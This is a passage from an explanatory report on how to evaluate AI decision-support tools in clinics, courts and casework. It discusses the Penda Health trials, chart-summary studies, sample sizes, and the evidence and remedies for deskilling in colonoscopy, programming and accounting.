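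Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions that are hard to check. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest that the training encouraged judges to decide first and then ask for help carrying out the decision. But judges with targeted training probably delegated more in total, because they sent more than eight times as many prompts as judges with general training. The share of prompts that delegated the judge's work would have had to fall by nearly 90% to keep the number of those prompts the same.

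### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced some of the best evidence on whether AI advice helps patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Almost all of the advice followed local guidelines, and 3.4% of responses contained a fabrication or clinical inaccuracy. One response expanded "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 62% of the visits, the officers changed nothing in their notes after reading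 the advice.

The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful part appeared in the final notes. By contrast, officers used the advice to reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 cases, which the researchers put at only 22% of the times they received beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

Part of the gap may exist because some harmful advice required no action, rather than because officers were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could follow that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. If officers tend to leave their notes alone, harmful advice of this kind will seem more persuasive than it is.

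The review had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients were better off. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. According to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, and most of the others worked for Penda.

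### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

A randomised trial followed, published on 26 June 2026 according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use a newer version of AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The newer version checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient might remember it when treating the next.

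The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, the need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted result favours the tool. After allowing for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more was plausible. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

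Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70% higher when the officer had the tool. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or identifying malnourished children.

Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes alone. The evidence for better notes is stronger than the evidence for better decisions, which NIHR Birmingham claimed in its headline. Antibiotic spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model. This is one sign that practice changed, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

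There are several reasons why better notes might not lead to fewer treatment failures. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so the tool had few failures to prevent. Penda already audited its officers' work, so clinics with weaker supervision might benefit more. The most important reason may be that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

### How many patients would it take?

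The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that gives advice. For a two-group trial, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × 1.5 / 0.9,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.5 allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and the 0.9 for losing track of a tenth of patients. Both are the trial's own assumptions.

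| Change to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1% | About 7,700 |
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1.8% | About 244,000 |
| Hospital admission or death from 0.4% to 0.3% | About 182,000 |

The trial aimed for 9,000 patients, which was enough to detect the benefit in the first row. The second row shows the benefit the trial estimated. Detecting that would take about 400 officers, each seeing 90 patients.

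Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest changes in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. The model would probably be out of date by the time a trial that large finished. GPT-4o was already old when their trial was published. To get around this, many clinics could run the same trial at once, or researchers could study patients for whom bad outcomes are more common. A trial needs only about 3,000 patients to detect a drop in failures from 20% to 15%.

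### Trials of chart summaries

Trials of AI summaries have mostly measured time and workload. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned to give 284 outpatient clinicians either Epic's chart summary tool or their usual software for 90 days, before the hospital system gave the tool to everyone. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), last updated in March 2026, contains no results.

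The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find it to prepare for an appointment, on a scale from 0 to 400. A clear improvement would not show that they made better decisions, because a summary that left out half the chart might also make preparation feel easier. The tool can process at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, which is about 4,000 words. At the time of registration, the software did not store its summaries in the patient's chart, so anyone investigating a mistake later might be unable to see what the doctor had read.

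In a trial at Duke University, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested the quality of work done with and without Scout, a tool that searches a patient's whole record, writes an answer and links each claim to its source. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five and only the ordinary record for the other five, in random order.

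The typical task took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, a saving of about 38%. The researchers had told participants to verify Scout's output, so this result is better evidence than one from a trial that ignores checking time. Senior doctors marked the work from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The results ruled out an average drop of more than half a point on any of the three.

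Such a test can miss rare but serious mistakes. If Scout lowered the score of one answer in 20 from 9 to 2, the average would drop by 0.35 points, within the half-point limit. The trial was also small, and Duke was testing its own tool. Still, people could check the output and save time on the same task, which is encouraging.

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 look for unsupported claims in Scout's output. People checked a sample by hand and found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors. An organisation that uses one model to monitor another should therefore check some of the monitoring model's results before using them to calculate an error rate.

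### What to measure

An organisation can often randomise a tool's roll-out, since staff rarely all get access on the same day. It can draw lots to decide who gets the tool first, and run it on the others' cases without showing them the output. That would allow all three comparisons at little extra cost. Randomising staff also avoids having the same person use the tool in some cases and not others, although colleagues in the same office may still share what they learn.

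Reviewers should count errors by type, because a tool can reduce one kind and increase another. In a bail court, the two types are releases that fail and bail that is set unnecessarily. For AI summaries, reviewers should look for decisions in which staff overlooked a fact or relied on a false one. They should also record whether the tool was right each time, so that managers can see whether staff are following good advice or bad. Managers should decide how serious each type of error is before they see the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose the weighting that favours the tool.

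Outcomes for the people affected matter most, but they are often rare or slow to appear. An asylum office could track how many refusals a tribunal overturns, and a clinic could track how many patients return with the same problem. If those numbers are too small, expert review of a sample of decisions is the next best measure. Reviewers should check what was done as well as what was written, for example by comparing the prescription with the note.

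Measurements of time saved should account for time spent checking and correcting. They should come from computer logs where possible, since people can overestimate how much time they save, as the doctors in the Stanford pilot did. A court should also follow its cases through to appeal, since a case that has to be heard again has not saved time.

Finally, an average can hide harm to a particular group. In Dane County, the framework's needless bail recommendations were especially common for non-white defendants. But only 8% of the cases involved non-white women, about 150 people across both arms, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect on them. Detecting a difference in effect between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. An organisation that can't include that many people can still publish each group's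 results with margins of error, and combine them with results from other organisations that use the same tool.

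## Keeping the skill to judge without the tool

A tool can improve decisions while people use it and still leave them less able to decide without it. Most trials would not detect this, because they compare results with and without the tool over a few months and don't measure changes in people's own ability. That ability can suffer in three ways.

| Term | Meaning | Whom to test without the tool | Comparison group |
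|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Losing an ability one already had, through reliance on a tool | Experienced users, before and after a period of use | Similar people who did not use it in the same period |
| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire an ability in training because a tool did the work | Trainees who learned with the tool | Trainees who learned without it, ideally assigned at random |
| Mis-skilling | Learning a wrong habit or belief from a tool's errors | Users, on the kinds of case the tool gets wrong | People who have never used it |

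For deskilling, the calculation is

loss due to the tool = users' fall in unaided score − non-users' fall in unaided score.

If caseworkers who use summaries fall from 80% to 72% on a test without them, and those who don't use summaries fall from 80% to 77%, the tool accounts for five of the eight points that the first group lost. Something else, such as harder cases or a tired workforce, accounts for the other three. Without the second group, an evaluator would attribute all eight points to the tool.

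### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and removing them helps to prevent it. A doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is

ADR = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies.

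Patients of doctors who find precancerous polyps in a higher share of colonoscopies are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. AI detection software analyses the video during the colonoscopy and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was used. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The researchers compared how often the doctors found adenomas or cancers in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with it.

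| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

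Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University who was not involved in the study, told the same outlet that an individual doctor's rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, who averaged about 42 colonoscopies in the first period. It is a weaker objection to the combined result, because chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large across 1,443 examinations.

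### What else could explain the fall

Before the AI arrived, the centres did 795 colonoscopies of the kind in the study. The number rose to 1,382 afterwards, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long each inspection took. The doctors' total workload may also have grown much less than these figures suggest, because the new patients partly replaced screening patients, whom the study did not count.

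The mix of patients may also have changed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could do little to adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

The detection rate in AI-assisted examinations was also below the rate before AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. The table would look the same if busier clinics or different patients had reduced detection by six points and the AI had then added three, or if the doctors had lost some of their skill and the AI had made up for half of the loss.

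Detection also fell unevenly, by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that had started highest and by about one and four points at the others. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it explains the average fall only if the first period was unusually good overall. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though the men's fall could be chance.

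A centre without AI over the same winter would have helped to settle the matter, but the study had none. After the AI arrived, the researchers randomised whether it was on or off. This helps to measure what the AI adds on the day, but it can't show what would have happened to the doctors if the AI had never arrived. Replying to letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), three of the researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating", which seems a fair description.

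If the effect is real, many other trials of this software could overstate its benefit, because they compare AI-assisted examinations with unassisted ones by doctors who also use the AI. In Poland, that comparison would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though detection was 28.4% before doctors began using it.

### Three other colonoscopy studies, three questions

A Japanese hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed detection there from 2021 to 2023, using 4,712 patients matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. They tracked each group of doctors with a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is

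running total = previous total + result − target rate,

where the result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not. A doctor who keeps beating the target produces a rising line, and a doctor who is losing skill produces one that flattens and then falls.

In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while those who started lower did not change significantly. This is evidence against a steady loss of skill. But experienced doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, some of the researchers were developers of the system.

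In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) gave 13 doctors AI software for colonoscopy and then took it away again, as reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies over three phases. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

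| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed detectably from its first. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower is outside that range.

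Both findings can be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the ability to see an adenoma but paid less attention on days without AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

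The finding of no change among the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and we might expect doctors at that stage to improve. Comparing them with a group that learned without AI over the same months would show whether no change was a good result. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a much larger study in American veterans' hospitals, reports what happened when randomly selected hospitals received the software. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals with it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. Detection also improved with the software in each of five groups of doctors, divided by their earlier detection rates. The study doesn't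 show how well doctors detect adenomas without the software after using it, though it is sometimes cited as reassurance.

This is good evidence that having the software available helps doctors find more adenomas, whatever their starting level. The study did not measure the same doctors working without the software, because the researchers did not know in which examinations the doctors had switched the AI on. They state that deskilling "remains undetermined".

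| Study | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | How do experienced doctors perform without AI while using it on other days? | Worse than before, for reasons that are unclear |
| Japan | Does performance without AI decline over three years of partial use? | No, at one hospital |
| Norway | How do doctors perform after AI is taken away? | About as before |
| US veterans | Do hospitals find more adenomas when AI is available? | Yes |

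A quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed in the veterans' study worried about relying too much on the software, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The survey did not measure their skill. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the software for all its hospitals, so it will have no comparison group for a study of deskilling.

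Dominitz also asks whether trainees will learn to look for the software's green boxes instead of polyps. That would be mis-skilling if the boxes regularly missed a type of polyp. Sessile serrated lesions, which can lead to cancer, are a plausible example, because having the software did not improve their detection in the veterans' hospitals. A trainee who learned from the boxes what a polyp looks like might overlook these lesions even with the AI off.

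One small result in colonoscopy runs counter to never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors who had trained with or without AI, and reports better quality after AI training. With only six doctors, differences in talent could easily produce such a result.

### Software engineers learning something new

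Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested never-skilling more directly in a randomised trial. They asked 52 software engineers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

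The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The gap was largest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The engineers who used AI were also not significantly faster, and some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three patterns, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, they asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. Their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, roughly matching or beating the average without AI. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious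 or capable ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, and their instructions were to work as fast as they could. An engineer who uses the library for a year might catch up. The trial also can't show that anyone lost an ability, since nobody knew Trio at the start.

Results from other trials differ on whether AI harms learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later. Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants across several trials, found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations. The findings are more consistent on who benefits, since the gains Contractor and Reyes found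 went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while the losses Liu and colleagues found fell mainly on people who asked for solutions.

### Accountants who lost their software

Deskilling can stay hidden as long as the tool works. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a rare case where it came to light. A Finnish IT company had used software for over a decade to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value each year. In 2015 it replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to its staff, who typically had to calculate depreciation in a spreadsheet.

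The accountants found the work burdensome, were unsure how to do procedures that the software had done for them, and thought mistakes were likely. The researchers conclude that automation had eroded the accountants' expertise without anyone noticing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper by the same group, says more generally that workers and managers may both be unaware of such a loss.

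This evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, and only two of the employees in the first round worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested their skills at any stage. People who have to do tedious work by hand again may call it difficult even if they remember how to do it. Someone who joined the company after the software arrived might never have learned the procedures (never-skilling). The case is useful mainly because it suggests that asking staff whether they still have a skill is a poor way to find out.

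Shen and Tamkin cite surveys of office workers that link frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking. These surveys have a similar weakness, because people who already find analysis difficult may use AI more.

### What this means for people who read files

Reading 50 pages of an asylum interview and noticing that two dates don't fit is not much like spotting an adenoma, a visual task that takes seconds, or learning a programming library. The interviews with British social workers about AI note-taking covered how they checked the output, but did not measure whether they could still write a good assessment alone.

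An agency could measure this fairly cheaply by giving caseworkers a transcript with no summary, asking them to list the facts the decision depends on, and comparing their lists with one that specialists had agreed on in advance. It would repeat the exercise with new transcripts a year later, and include an office that had not yet received the tool.

The Home Office can no longer do the last part, because all its asylum caseworkers already have the summary tool. If caseworkers keep leaving at close to the earlier rate of 42% a year, within a few years most of those in the job will never have decided a claim without summaries. Caseworkers never learning the skill (never-skilling) may therefore matter more there than caseworkers losing it (deskilling), and a study of veterans would miss those who never learned it.

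### Can some skills safely lapse?

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happened in Poland. They argue that a doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps can spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about a lesion. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and say it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading.

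Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable. If it is off in a share q of cases, the average detection rate is

(1 − q) × rate with the tool + q × rate without it.

If unaided detection by doctors in the veterans' hospitals fell by six percentage points, as it did in Poland, their detection rate would be 54.9% with AI and 44.7% without it, compared with 50.7% before AI was introduced. Patients would be better off on average unless the AI was off in more than about 41% of examinations. On the Polish figures, patients would be worse off even if the AI was always on, because the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before it was introduced.

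A judge or caseworker who must catch the tool's errors needs the skill in every case, whereas this calculation treats it as a backup for days when the tool is missing. A caseworker can notice that a summary has left out a threat only if they know that threats matter to the claim and where in an interview to look for one. Penttinen makes a similar distinction in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*. Letting obsolete skills go is necessary to benefit from automation, but it is a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough.

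Overseeing a task may not require every skill involved in doing it. Shen and Tamkin accept this for programming. They expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI or a web search can fix syntax errors. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise what an AI writes, and the AI group did worse on them.

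It seems reasonable to let a skill lapse when the tool is dependable and nobody relies on the person to catch its errors. Court staff lose nothing important by never adding up a defendant's points on the Public Safety Assessment by hand, but a judge still has to know which facts the score already counts. People who use AI summaries most need to keep the skill of finding what matters in a record, because most of the serious errors in the summaries are omissions.

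### Comparing the remedies

Doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study proposed regular sessions with the AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, want them for trainees, while van de Sande and colleagues want them for everyone, in routine work or simulation. Neither letter included a test of the idea. The Polish data give some reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough, since those doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it in the second period and their detection still fell. The Japanese doctors also worked without AI in half of the rooms, but their detection did not fall. What doctors do in the sessions may matter more than how many sessions they have, and they will probably learn more if they get feedback on missed polyps than if they just work without the AI.

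People who form their own answer before opening the tool get practice in every case, not just in occasional sessions. Learning research supports this habit indirectly, because people tend to remember what they have worked out for themselves. Experiments that compared answering before and after seeing the tool's output measured accuracy on each case, so they don't show whether the habit preserves skill over years. The habit also suits some kinds of work better than others. A caseworker can write down the key facts before opening a summary, but a doctor doing a colonoscopy has little chance to judge first, because the software marks a polyp as soon as it appears on the screen.

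Periodic tests can reveal a loss of skill but can't prevent it on their own. Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to monitor their own detection rates with and without AI. One doctor's rates would be too imprecise, because an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A department could collect that many, but an individual would do better to take a test made up of recorded cases with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong.

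A fourth remedy, showing people how they are using the tool, has direct experimental support. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions online and then take a test without AI. During practice, an AI assistant gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that implied for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

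The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for the whole answer, and raised the odds of success on the later test by about half. Someone who would otherwise get 60% right would get about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. This was a short exercise in school arithmetic, and professionals under pressure might dismiss such messages as they dismiss other alerts. Still, the messages are easy to add and leave the tool fully available.

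Designers can also limit the tool to giving hints instead of answers. Maier and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils with unrestricted ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice and worse in the exam that followed. Pupils who used a version with such limits did not do worse in the exam. But people may get around the limits by opening another chatbot, and a hint is little use to a doctor who needs an answer now.

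| Remedy | Evidence on unaided skill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without AI | Proposals, with mixed signs from Poland and Japan | People lose the tool's help during the session |
| Own answer first | Indirect, from research on learning | Takes time in every case |
| Periodic tests | None needed to justify measuring, but tests alone restore nothing | Small samples are unreliable |
| Feedback on AI use | One randomised experiment with 704 people | Tested on fractions, over a short period |
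| Hints instead of answers | Field experiment with school pupils | Easy to avoid, and unsuited to urgent work |

The effects of practising without AI also vary greatly between jobs. Based on the veterans' hospitals' figures, doctors who switched the software off for 100 colonoscopies would find adenomas in about five fewer patients, so it is better to practise on recorded videos than in real examinations. A caseworker who reads a transcript without its summary doesn't put the applicant at a similar disadvantage, but takes about 23 minutes longer, going by the Home Office's pilot. An office could do this for one case in ten and still keep 90% of the time the tool saves. New caseworkers should probably do far more of their early cases this way, with a supervisor comparing their list of key facts with the transcript before anyone opens the summary.
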